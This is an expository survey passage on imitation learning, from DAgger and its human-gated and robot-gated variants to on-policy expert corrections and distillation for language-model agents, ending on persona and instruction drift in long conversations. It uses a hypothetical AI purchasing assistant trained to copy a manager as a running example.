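Retraining changes the assistant, and the new version reaches new situations, so the existing labels always describe its predecessors. Ross and colleagues therefore treat the rounds as a repeated guessing game. They score each version on the situations it reaches itself, then choose as the next version the policy that would have done best on everything so far. For suitable loss functions, the average score over many rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. At least one version must do as well as the average, so if the versions err on an average of 2% of their own situations, at least one errs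 on 2% or less.

The number of rounds this requires is roughly proportional to uT, even with unlimited data in each round. With a fixed number of runs per round, the proven requirement rises to the order of u²T². The bound is also weak when u or ε is large. It becomes quadratic in T again if mistakes can't be undone, and ε stays high if the manager uses information the assistant lacks, however many rounds she labels.

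### Early tests on video games

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, with a human demonstrator supplying the correct steering for each game image. The track floats in space, so a kart that steers badly falls off. Behavioral cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the human's laps were nearly all alike. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 images per round. With its policy steering, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of training and never after 15.

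In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The program always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned Mario often got stuck against them and had no example of how to get free. With DAgger, Mario reached such places during training and learned to get past them. After 20 rounds, it covered an average distance of 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long. Mario got slightly further when the program made some of the moves in the early rounds (3,030 against 2,980), perhaps because it otherwise spent those rounds stuck in the same spots.

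In a third test, reading handwritten words letter by letter, DAgger gave a smaller gain, raising accuracy from 83.6% with ordinary training to 85.5%. The program's own output affected its input only through its guess at the previous letter, so its mistakes could do little damage.

Fifteen laps take under an hour to drive, but fifteen quarters of purchase requests would take almost four years and require 4,500 labels, more than the manager's entire log contains. A company would therefore have to simulate most of the rounds.

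### When a disaster counts as one mistake

DAgger treats all disagreements with the demonstrator as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of learning to drive near a cliff. An imitator that drives off the edge becomes easy to train, because from then on the demonstrator would keep the wheel straight. Similarly, an assistant could spend the quarter's whole budget on the first of 300 requests. Both the manager and the assistant would then refuse the other 299 for lack of money, so they would agree in 99.7% of the situations the assistant reached. The large u in the bound reflects this danger, but DAgger's training does nothing to avoid it.

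Their alternative, AggreVaTe, trains the imitator to choose actions with low later costs. The imitator acts up to a randomly chosen step and tries one action, and then the demonstrator finishes the run. The total cost from that step onward becomes the training label. The guarantee again grows linearly with T. The drawback is that each run yields one example and the demonstrator has to finish it, unless she can estimate the cost herself.

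Those costs also apply only if a skilled person finishes the run, but the agent will soon have to finish it alone. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short road beside a cliff and a longer, safe one. The demonstrator can drive the short road safely, so its estimated cost is low. An imitator that can't drive it would still learn to take it, and would eventually fall off the cliff.

### Why people find it hard to label

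Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that a driver labelling the situations an imitator reaches gives worse labels when the car doesn't reliably respond to their steering. If β, the probability that the driver's action is the one executed, is 0, the driver's steering never takes effect and they get no feedback from the car. If β is higher, control passes back and forth at random, which feels like a delay in the steering. People respond to such delays by changing how they drive, and they often overcorrect, as pilots can when they make an aircraft oscillate. The imitator may then learn habits the driver doesn't have when driving alone.

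Kelly and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-lane road where a car had to weave between parked cars. DAgger's policies became unstable in the later rounds, when a lower β gave the imitator more control. The researchers suspect that poorer labels caused the instability.

Purchase approvals have no steering delay, but labeling them is still hard. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) points out that people struggle to judge what is right in situations they would never have got into themselves. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) adds that people act on their memories as well as on the current situation, so they may label the same situation differently at different times. If the assistant overspends in May, the manager can read the figures, but she lacks the memories she would have from making those decisions herself. A program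 or language model used as the demonstrator has fewer of these problems, so tests with one probably overstate how well DAgger works with people.

### Letting the person decide when to step in

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets a person take over whenever the imitator seems to be in trouble. The person keeps full control until they hand it back, and only data from these periods is added to the training set. In the driving test, all methods started from a policy trained on 10,000 labels and then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Policies trained with HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than those trained with DAgger or behavioral cloning, as measured by collisions and how often the car left the road. Kelly and colleagues also trained and tested policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles.

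The person has to watch all the time, and the method is unsuitable where she can't spot danger and react quickly. It also collects labels only in situations that alarm her. A manager would probably step in over a strange contract but not over an order for one monitor too many, so small errors that slowly use up the budget would go uncorrected. DAgger's theorem concerns errors averaged over all the situations the imitator reaches, so it doesn't automatically apply to this method.

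### Letting the agent ask for help

A manager who has to watch her assistant all day gains little from having one. Later methods therefore let the agent decide when to ask. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of times control switches to her, L is the time lost in each switch, and I is the time she spends acting once she has control. Suppose the manager needs ten minutes to get back into the details and two minutes for each decision. Twelve separate questions cost her 144 minutes, while three batches of four cost 54.

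With ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help when a situation is either novel or risky. The method measures novelty by training several policies on different samples of the demonstrations and checking how much their proposed actions differ. It measures risk by estimating the chance that the robot will fail to complete the task from there. Novelty alone would miss familiar steps that leave no room for error, such as bringing a fork to someone's mouth. The person sets how often she is willing to be interrupted. If she chooses 1% of steps, the robot requests help when either score is in the top 1% of those seen so far.

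Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's performance on their own task by 58%. The robots also completed every run of a simulated task and a real cable-routing task, but only when they could still ask for help during the test.

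*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) introduces AIM, which predicts when the demonstrator would step in. AIM learns to score the demonstrator's actions at −1, and the agent's actions at +1 if they differ from the demonstrator's by more than a set amount. It also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so that the agent can request help before making a mistake. As the agent improves, fewer of its actions score highly, so it requests help less often.

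The table shows how often each trained agent succeeded without help. Each method could use at most 2,000 steps of the demonstrator's attention. The time HG-DAgger's demonstrator spent watching counted toward that limit, so HG-DAgger collected fewer labels.

| Method | Labels, driving | Success, driving | Labels, grid maze | Success, grid maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 2,000 | 33% | 2,000 | 1% |
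| HG-DAgger | 900 | 61% | 200 | 20% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 58% | 2,000 | 42% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 82% | 400 | 63% |
| The demonstrator itself | | 84% | | 78% |

AIM almost matched the demonstrator at driving, but the demonstrator was a trained program rather than a person. The program stepped in whenever the agent's action differed from its own by more than a set amount, which is the rule AIM learns to predict. People step in less consistently, so AIM's advantage may be smaller with a human demonstrator.

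### Judging by results instead of actions

An agent can also base its requests for help on how the task is going. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate model to estimate a robot's progress from camera images and a written instruction. The robot calls a person if its estimated progress drops sharply (for example, when it lets go of a block) or stalls (for example, when it keeps missing a grasp). The same settings worked across tasks.

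On four tasks with a real robot arm, two rounds of Reward-DAgger, with human operators giving the corrections, raised the number of runs that succeeded without help from 39 of 80 to 51. Starting from the same policy, ThriftyDAgger reached 42, and Diff-DAgger, which requests help when the policy is uncertain about its action, reached 44. Reward-DAgger did best or tied for best on three of the four tasks, but with 20 runs per task, differences this small could be due to chance.

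The researchers also report "return on human effort", the success rate with help divided by one plus the share of runs in which the person takes over. A robot that always succeeds scores 1 if it never needs help and 0.5 if the person takes over in every run. After two rounds, Reward-DAgger scored between 0.59 and 0.77 and ThriftyDAgger between 0.42 and 0.56. In these tests, the operator judged whether a rescue was still possible but did not carry it out. The measure does not account for how long each takeover lasts.

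The robot requests help only after something has visibly gone wrong. That is acceptable for a mistake like dropping a block, but the request is useless if the mistake can't be undone, such as signing a contract that nobody can cancel.

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) instead computes in advance which situations the demonstrator is likely to be in at each moment of a run. The demonstrator takes over only when the imitator leaves that range or gets too near its edge. Until then, the imitator can act differently from the demonstrator. In tests with trained programs as demonstrators, the demonstrator took control of a simulated running robot an average of 84 times before the imitator mastered the task, compared with 536 for an earlier method called LazyDAgger. A second table in the paper gives 30.5 and 316, also a large reduction. The imitator's final reward on that task was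 about 10% lower.

This would be simple to try in purchasing. The assistant could use the log to work out how much of the budget the manager usually had left in each week of a quarter, and consult her whenever its own remaining budget fell outside that range. This check would not catch an assistant that bought the wrong things while spending a normal amount.

### Correcting a robot while it works

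*Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shortens the rounds by retraining a two-armed robot while it works under supervision. The system releases an updated policy after every five successful runs. In one session of about 22 minutes, the robot learned to fit a screwdriver bit into a holder. The operator controlled it for roughly 48 seconds (3.69% of the time) but had to supervise throughout. Takeovers became rarer during the session, although Gu and colleagues caution that this trend alone doesn't prove the robot was learning.

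They then tested the robot without help, and it completed 80% of the task's milestones, compared with 65% when the training data didn't label which actions were the human's and which were the robot's own. The imitators that Ortega and colleagues studied went wrong because they treated their own guesses as informed choices by the demonstrator. Labeling who chose each action avoids that confusion, though Gu and colleagues added the labels so that the robot could learn from both kinds of action. On all four tasks they tried, the final results were about as good as when they collected all the corrections first and trained afterwards.

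### Creating mistakes to learn from

Adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions, as in Zhang and colleagues' proof, can limit compounding errors without her having to watch the imitator. DART (Laskey and colleagues, 2017) also matches the noise to the imitator's mistakes. Wang and Kantor explain in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) that DART compares the imitator's actions with the demonstrator's to find the directions in which they differ, then scales the noise to the total error expected of the finished imitator. If the imitator tends to drift left and right but not up and down, the noise is mostly sideways.

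Adding noise during a demonstration forces the demonstrator to work while being disturbed, and developers have to guess how large the imitator's final errors will be. Wang and Kantor avoid both problems by adding the noise afterwards. They estimate the imitator's typical errors by comparing its predictions with recorded corrections. They then place a simulated robot slightly off the recorded path and compute a smooth movement back to it, which becomes a new training example.

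In a simple simulated reaching task with a planning program as the demonstrator, behavioral cloning succeeded 68.0% of the time. Five rounds of HG-DAgger raised this to 87.3%, and adding calculated noise raised it to 89.3%. The best amount of noise fell as the imitator improved, and too much noise in later rounds made the imitator worse.

In a more realistic simulation, where a robot arm had to reach an engine lever through a narrow gap, two rounds of HG-DAgger left the success rate almost unchanged (58.1%, compared with 58.0% for cloning). Most failures were collisions within the first second, which left little time to intervene. With noise, the success rate was 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, with standard errors of four to five percentage points.

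A robot arm's path back can be computed because geometry determines which movements lead there, but there is no formula for how a particular manager would get an overspent department back within its budget. The equivalent of DART for her is the exercise suggested earlier, in which she decides on requests under budgets the company has deliberately altered.

### An imitator that asks less and less

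DAgger relies on repeated runs that start from similar conditions, but some tasks can't be restarted, such as managing a company's relationship with a supplier. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator for a single run without resets. The imitator has no separate training phase and can ask the demonstrator for a decision at any step.

The imitator starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each weighted by how plausible it is. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every decision the demonstrator makes. At each step, the imitator ranks the candidates by weight and keeps those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that candidate and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining candidate gives that action. These probabilities usually add up to less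 than 100%, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the probability left over.

Suppose three candidate models of the manager remain, and an employee requests a standing desk:

| | Approve | Refuse | Ask the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 90% | 10% | |
| Candidate B | 80% | 20% | |
| Candidate C | 60% | 40% | |
| What the assistant does | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If the manager's later decisions rule out B and C, the assistant stops asking and approves 90% of such requests. It asks only when the candidates disagree, so her inconsistency alone doesn't make it keep asking.

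Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million candidate models and queried the demonstrator about 487 times on average over 32,768 steps. Three steps in eight involved a client, so it asked for help with about one request in 25. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes, and none quit in 20 simulations.

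They prove that the chance of asking shrinks toward zero over time and that the imitator's choices approach the demonstrator's. These results, and the limit on unlikely events described earlier, rest on four conditions:

- One of the candidate models is exactly right. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic.
- α is far smaller than the weight the correct model starts with. The chance that the imitator ever drops the correct model is at most α divided by that weight.
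- Neither the world nor the demonstrator reacts to *who* made a decision. Employees who request more once they know that software approves their orders would violate this condition, which the limit on unlikely events requires.
- The demonstrator answers whenever the imitator asks.

The proofs' great strength is that they assume nothing about how the world works, but their numerical limits are extremely loose. The theorem limits the sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking. If all the travel agent's candidate models start with equal weight, that limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum could never exceed 32,768 in the simulation. The limit on unlikely events is similarly loose: over 300 steps with the same settings, it falls below 100% only for events to which the demonstrator gives a probability smaller than about 10 to the power of −10¹⁸. The theorems show that such an imitator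 is possible in principle, but the simulation is better evidence of how it might perform.

### After the last answer

DAgger's guarantee applies to the finished policy, so it still holds after the company stops asking the manager, provided the next quarter resembles those in training. It doesn't cover a year-long run without a reset, because T was one quarter. If a supplier doubles its prices, ε no longer applies to the situations the assistant meets, and the theorem doesn't rule out a mistake at every step. AggreVaTe has the same limitation. Training with noise prepares an imitator for disturbances like those in its training, but a price shock may be much larger.

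An agent that learned to ask for help may still detect trouble after the demonstrator stops supervising, but someone has to decide in advance what it does when nobody answers. Success rates measured with a person on call, such as ThriftyDAgger's perfect scores, no longer apply. The relevant rates are those from unaided runs, and they apply only to tasks like the ones tested.

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed loses its original guarantee, but it still provides some protection if it stops acting at its first unanswered question. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its candidate models assigns, so it never makes an action more likely than the correct model does, provided that model is still a candidate. Any sequence of decisions before it stops is therefore no more likely than it would have been with the manager in charge. This holds even if prices double,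 as long as the correct model covers how she would respond. However, the candidates will probably disagree about such an unfamiliar situation, so the assistant may stop almost immediately.

A company that won't accept an assistant that stops could instead have it act anyway, scaling up the probabilities of its other actions until they add to 100%. If the chance of asking was 1% at each step, a sequence of 300 decisions could become up to 20 times as likely as it was under the manager. At 0.1%, the factor is at most 1.35. The company would therefore want the assistant to have almost stopped asking before handover. The assistant learns nothing from unanswered questions, so there is no reason to expect it to ask less often afterwards.

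## Divergence and correction in language-model agents

A language-model agent normally rereads the whole run before each action, including its instructions, earlier reasoning, tool calls and their results. If the purchasing assistant writes in April that the manager is relaxed about monitors, that sentence is still in its input in May, along with the budget it has overspent.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* that covariate shift can arise in the agent's own text as well as in the world it acts on. In one of their examples, a 32-billion-parameter model has to find out why a program doesn't skip the files it should ignore. For 29 turns it reads the same three files piece by piece, starting again each time it reaches the end. It edits nothing, so the code is unchanged, but the model's input is now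 mostly a record of opening files, which probably makes opening another file the most likely next step. The demonstrator, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then takes over. It reads two more pieces and identifies the bug, which is in a file the imitator had already read to the end.

An agent can drift like this without making a mistake. Lauffer notes in *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* that a different approach to the same problem also produces a history the demonstrator would not have produced.

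### Measuring drift turn by turn

Lauffer and colleagues measured this drift in two models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that had learned to repair software by cloning Claude's runs. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected 50 runs from each model on ten software problems.
2. At every turn, they used an embedding model to turn the run so far into a list of 4,096 numbers. Texts with similar content get similar numbers.
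3. For each turn, they drew groups of ten runs and fitted a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution with a center and a spread) to each group's numbers.
4. They calculated the Fréchet distance between the imitator's Gaussians and the demonstrator's, and averaged the results.

If each run were a single number instead of 4,096, the squared Fréchet distance would be

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ is the center of each distribution and σ its spread. The distance grows if the imitator's runs are different on average, or if they vary more or less than the demonstrator's.

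Runs by a single agent also spread out over time, which could increase the distance even without any imitation error. To check this, the researchers compared some of the demonstrator's runs with its other runs, and that distance stayed low throughout. The distance between imitator and demonstrator dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more steadily. The early dip may reflect the routine file search that tends to begin these runs.

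The rising curve is good evidence of covariate shift, but it doesn't show that the imitator's choices get worse. Each embedding covers the whole history, so an early difference remains part of every later embedding. If an imitator diverged at turn 12 and then did exactly what the demonstrator would have done in its position, its embedding could still be some distance from the demonstrator's at turn 50.

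Embedding distance is also a poor guide to success. Lauffer reports very similar curves for the two imitators, but their published success rates on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, are 15.2% for the smaller model and 40.2% for the larger. The measure could also miss a small but costly error. If the purchasing assistant typed an extra zero on an order, the embedding of a long history would hardly change. Ten runs are far too few to estimate the spread of 4,096 numbers precisely, so the curve's shape, compared with the demonstrator-only baseline, is more informative than its exact height.

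### Comparing what each would do next

A more direct measure is to give both models the same history and compare the probabilities they assign to the next action. The usual summary is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. In the version that averages over the imitator's choices, it is

KL = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)], summed over the possible actions a

where p is the imitator's probability and q the demonstrator's. Suppose the assistant approves a certain request with probability 90%. If the manager would also approve it 90% of the time, the divergence is 0. It is about 0.37 if she would approve it half the time, and about 3.8 if she would approve it 1% of the time. An action that the demonstrator would almost never take therefore adds a lot. Language models choose one token at a time, so researchers calculate the divergence for each token and add up or average the results.

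In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the KL divergence between imitator and demonstrator in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as finding a sandwich and heating it. They trained a 3-billion-parameter imitator with each of two larger language models as the demonstrator, and the divergence rose from turn to turn with both. Earlier differences aren't automatically counted again at later turns, because the imitator and demonstrator are compared as they continue from the same history.

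Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the rise still has two possible explanations. The imitator may be failing to do what the demonstrator would do, or it may have reached situations so unfamiliar that the demonstrator itself is unsure. The distinction matters for anyone trying to correct the imitator, although Wang and colleagues treat it as unimportant because errors accumulate either way. The imitator needs the demonstrator's answer in the first case, but copying that answer may not help when the demonstrator is also unsure.

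Failed tool calls seem to increase divergence. *SOD* (2026), a paper on training small agents, found that divergence grows faster than linearly with the number of consecutive failures.

Li and colleagues measured how divergence changes during training. They had a 4-billion-parameter imitator attempt 100 software tasks and compared its probabilities with the demonstrator's on the histories the imitator had produced. Behavioral cloning first lowered the average divergence from about 0.27 to 0.10 per token, but further cloning raised it to about 0.126, making the imitator less like its demonstrator in the situations it reached. With DAgger, the divergence stayed close to 0.10.

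### Letting the demonstrator finish the run

Lauffer and colleagues call their remedy on-policy expert corrections. The imitator begins a run, and at a random point within the first 30 turns the demonstrator takes over and finishes it. The researchers discard runs whose final code fails the tests, then train the imitator only on the demonstrator's turns in the remaining runs. A purchasing equivalent might be an assistant handling April's orders and the manager taking over for May and June.

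This method records a whole recovery, whereas DAgger would collect one correct action for each situation. It also takes less compute, because the demonstrator processes the imitator's long history only once, when it takes over. But the method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee.

On SWE-bench Verified, the corrections improved on behavioral cloning by a relative 14% for the 7-billion-parameter imitator and 13% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The larger model solved 23 more of the 500 problems (39.0% instead of 34.4%) with about the same number of training runs. Half of those runs were ordinary demonstrations, since mixing demonstrations with corrected runs worked better than using either alone. The demonstrator was Claude for the larger model and an open 32-billion-parameter model for the smaller one.

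The best version of the larger model, trained on more demonstrations, solved 40.0%. When the researchers also trained it on the imitator's own turns, it solved 31.8%, hardly better than the 31.2% it had started from. Keeping repetitive runs in the training data lowered the score from 40.0% to 36.4%. These made up less than 4% of the runs and had all passed the tests, so a model can evidently learn bad habits even from successful runs.

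The corrections didn't stop the looping in the example above. Among runs that ended without a submitted solution, an AI judge classified 58% as stuck in a loop before the training and 54% after.

### Labels for every turn or every token

Li and colleagues apply DAgger, treating each turn as one step. The demonstrator takes many of the turns in the early rounds. This helps because a weak imitator acting alone often gets stuck before it reaches any situation worth learning from.

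On-policy distillation corrects the imitator token by token. The imitator writes the whole run, and the demonstrator, another language model, only reads it and assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each position. Training then moves the imitator's probabilities toward the demonstrator's. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) explains that some versions compare probabilities across the full vocabulary at each position, some across a short list of candidates, and some only for the token that the imitator chose. In this last version, if the imitator gave its token a probability of 90% and the demonstrator gives it 10%, the score is ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. The negative score leads training to make that token less likely, without the demonstrator having to write a better one.

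Li and colleagues compared these methods on 466 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. In every row except the first, the imitator learned from the same 30-billion-parameter demonstrator.

| Training | 4-billion imitator | 8-billion imitator |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Behavioral cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| The imitator starts, the demonstrator finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
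| Turn-by-turn DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beats on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger, or about 17 or 18 problems. That is encouraging, but chance could account for part of the lead. These percentages can't be compared with those of Lauffer and colleagues, who used different models, training tasks and tools. Both sets of results come from small research models, so they don't show how well the strongest current agents repair software.

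The ranking isn't the same everywhere. In ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues found that on-policy distillation brought a 3-billion-parameter imitator to 66% success, compared with 32% for cloning. But the method failed with their smallest imitators. One with 1.7 billion parameters kept moving further from its demonstrator during training and finished with 0.3% success.

### When the demonstrator is lost too

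DAgger and on-policy distillation both assume that the demonstrator gives good advice wherever the imitator ends up. But a strong model can do surprisingly badly when it has to continue someone else's work. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one demonstrator, Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics problems along with the beginning, or prefix, of a weaker model's attempt. The last column gives results for a second demonstrator, with 7 billion parameters, continuing a different weak model's attempts.

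| Share of the weaker model's attempt already written | Qwen3-4B solves | The 7-billion model solves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 46.6% |
| 50% | 28.9% | 37.1% |
| 90% | 22.4% | 36.5% |

The experiment lacks a control in which each demonstrator continues its own half-finished attempts, so part of the drop may come from the length of the text or the difficulty of resuming any unfinished solution. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) partly fills this gap by separating the imitator's successful attempts from its failed ones. The demonstrator's accuracy fell markedly as prefixes from failed attempts got longer, which suggests that mistakes in the text cause much of the drop. These were single-answer mathematics tasks, and the size of the drop is less clear for agents that use tools.

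Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, call this dilemma the "prefix trap". Ideally, the imitator would learn the best action in each situation it will actually meet. In practice, it learns the demonstrator's action in whatever situations the training data contains. They prove that the difference between the ideal and the actual training objective is at most the sum, over the steps of a run, of

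2B × (mismatch between the training histories and the imitator's own) + (unreliability of the demonstrator on the training histories)

where B is the largest possible loss on one step. If all the histories come from the imitator, the first term is zero, but the second may be large. If they all come from the demonstrator, its advice is reliable but concerns situations the imitator may never reach. Neither extreme is always best.

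Their own method replays the demonstrator's recorded histories, lets the imitator write only the next action, and has the demonstrator score that action. It samples early steps more often because the imitator would probably have reached those situations by itself. Each step is 60% as likely to be sampled as the one before, so the fifth is about 13% as likely as the first.

On mathematics problems with a programming tool, this raised a 4-billion-parameter imitator's average score by 1.4 to 2.7 points over ordinary on-policy distillation, depending on the demonstrator. On search tasks the two methods nearly tied, perhaps because the demonstrator's advice was still reliable there. Replaying histories from a model stronger than the demonstrator made the imitator worse. How reliable the demonstrator's advice is therefore seems to depend on how familiar the history is, as well as how good it is.

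Wang and colleagues instead try to keep both models out of situations they handle badly, by limiting runs to one turn at first and lengthening them as training proceeds. In ALFWorld, this raised the 3-billion-parameter imitator from 66% to 81%, close to its demonstrator's 86%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, which had been failing, reached about 24%. In a variant, the demonstrator plays the opening of a successful run and the imitator learns to finish it, taking over a little earlier each time.

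*Teacher Should Think Ahead* (2026) found that a demonstrator becomes more certain as it continues from the imitator's text. Letting the demonstrator continue for a few more steps therefore makes its guidance steadier, but too many steps lead it away from the situations the imitator will encounter.

Zhang and colleagues instead train the demonstrator. They reward it for reaching the right answer from the weaker model's unfinished attempts, then use it for ordinary on-policy distillation. The demonstrator, Qwen3-4B, went from succeeding 28.9% of the time from a half-finished attempt to 49.9%, and the average score of the imitator it taught rose from 31.5% to 35.3%. But the demonstrator's score on fresh problems fell by 6.6 points. Training had changed it somewhat, which is acceptable if the goal is correct answers. If an assistant is meant to copy one particular manager, however, a course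 in rescuing overspent budgets might make her a better teacher but also change the judgment it is supposed to learn.

A demonstrator can still help an agent after some mistakes. *PivotOPD* (2026) looks for the turn at which an agent's action departs from the correct one and concludes that such mistakes are largely recoverable. It trains the imitator both to avoid the mistake and to recover from it during the next few turns. This conclusion may not extend to purchasing, because a signed contract is harder to undo than a misplaced object in ALFWorld.

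### What a human demonstrator could supply

The demonstrator in all these experiments is another language model. Lauffer and colleagues suggest their method could also use human experts, but they didn't test this. A human can't do on-policy distillation in its usual form, because people can't state the probability of every word they might have written next. The manager could perhaps estimate that she would approve a request about seven times in ten, but that is a rough probability for a whole decision rather than for each possible word.

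The demonstrator could take over a run partway through, or say what she would have done at a given turn, but her time is limited. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tested how much of a run she has to complete. For command-line programming tasks, the researchers first trained an imitator on 1,520 full demonstrations, then had the demonstrator continue 760 of the imitator's runs for at most three turns each. The resulting model scored 5.4 percentage points higher than the best model trained only on full demonstrations, of which the researchers had up to 15,209, and required 83% less spending on the demonstrator. The saving is more certain than the size of the gain, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 10.4 points.

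Taking three turns instead of one also raised the score by 7.8 points and cost only 11% more, since most of the expense of a takeover is in reading the history. The same should be true of a person. If the manager again needs ten minutes to get into the details and two for each decision, 760 takeovers would take her 152 hours with one decision each and 203 with three. She would provide three times as many examples in a third more time, but it would still be five weeks of full-time work.

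She could save some of that by taking over only the runs that go wrong. On two other benchmarks, restricting the demonstrator to failed runs cut its cost by 30% and 42%. But those researchers had automatic checks to identify the failures. A purchasing department has no such check to catch the assistant approving a desk the manager would have refused, so someone would have to find those runs first.

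Language models also answer in a fixed form, whereas people correct each other in many ways. *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026) describes a system in which the agent shows its plan before it starts, so that a person can correct a particular part. One comment on a quarterly purchasing plan could affect dozens of later decisions, so it is a better use of the manager's time than dozens of separate labels.

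It is not known whether a person's advice gets worse as quickly as a model's on unfamiliar histories. The manager would not remember making the earlier decisions, but she would know that the assistant had made them. Lauffer and colleagues didn't tell their demonstrator that a different model had begun the run, so it may have relied on the earlier steps too much. The manager could discard the assistant's reasoning, phone the supplier and start again.

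After handover, nobody takes over the assistant's runs, and its history keeps getting longer. The company could at least restart the assistant every quarter with the manager's past decisions in its prompt instead of the assistant's own. In ALFWorld, imitators were closest to their demonstrators in the early turns, so restarting might keep the assistant nearer to the manager's judgment. None of these studies tested such restarts, and a restart would not recover money the assistant had already spent.

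## How an assigned persona fades in long conversations

Restarting an assistant every quarter might also limit persona drift, the fading of an assigned character over a long conversation. Persona drift differs from task error. After a hundred requests, an assistant imitating the purchasing manager might still compare prices correctly and stay within budget, but write in a generic, polite style and approve standing desks she would refuse.

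### A hundred rounds in character

In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues told seven language models to play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott, the manager from *The Office*. Each conversation ran for just over 100 rounds of one user message and one reply. In half the conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in the rest the user asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon.

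The researchers cut each finished conversation at ten points, from its start to its end, and added the same test questions after each cut. Only the length of the preceding conversation changed. A separate language model scored most of the answers.

The models' knowledge of their character's background, their use of its style and their ability to stay in character all declined, more steeply when the user wanted practical help. Their answers to a personality test moved away from the character's traits and toward those of the same model with no role. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a model in character from the same model without a role had fallen by 41%. All the conversations were short enough for the models to process. Larger models lost less of their character, but even the largest lost a significant amount.

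Some other scores improved as the characters faded. Models playing a role followed general instructions less well than the same models without one, but this gap gradually closed in the interviews. The models also refused harmful requests more often as their characters faded. So a company that checks only whether its twin does good work might see the results improve while the twin becomes a worse copy. Purchase requests are much more like the practical conversations than like the interviews.

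### Fading instructions

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* that models drift from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. They let two copies of a model talk to each other, each with its own instruction, such as "Always reply in French." At every round they swapped the partner's message for a fixed question and used a short program to check whether the reply still followed the instruction. Across 200 conversations with Llama 2, the replies followed the instruction less and less as the rounds went on.

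Their explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. In each of the model's attention heads, the weights α add up to 1, so the instruction's share at step t is

π(t) = Σ α_{t,i}, summed over the instruction's tokens i

The instruction's share of the model's attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If every token had equal weight, the share would instead decline steadily as the conversation grew, and a 200-token instruction would have 10% after 2,000 tokens and 1% after 20,000. Artificially increasing the instruction's weight with a method called split-softmax gave a better balance between stability and performance than two alternatives did.

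The paper presents fading attention as a hypothesis about the cause of drift, because its evidence shows only that the two occur together. The attention plot also comes from a single head in a much smaller model than the one whose drift was measured. Conversation length can't be the full explanation, since Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that practical conversations eroded a character more than interviews of the same length.

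### The Assistant Axis

Another possibility is that the model returns to the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character inside three open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters:

1. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role they wrote five prompts and asked 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers.
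2. They kept the answers in which the model took on the role and averaged its activations, the numbers it computes internally while writing.
3. They did the same for the model answering as its ordinary self.
4. They subtracted the average of all the fully played roles from the ordinary average. The result is a direction in the space of activations, which they call the Assistant Axis.

Projecting a later reply's activations onto this axis gives one number, which is higher when the model is closer to its usual character.

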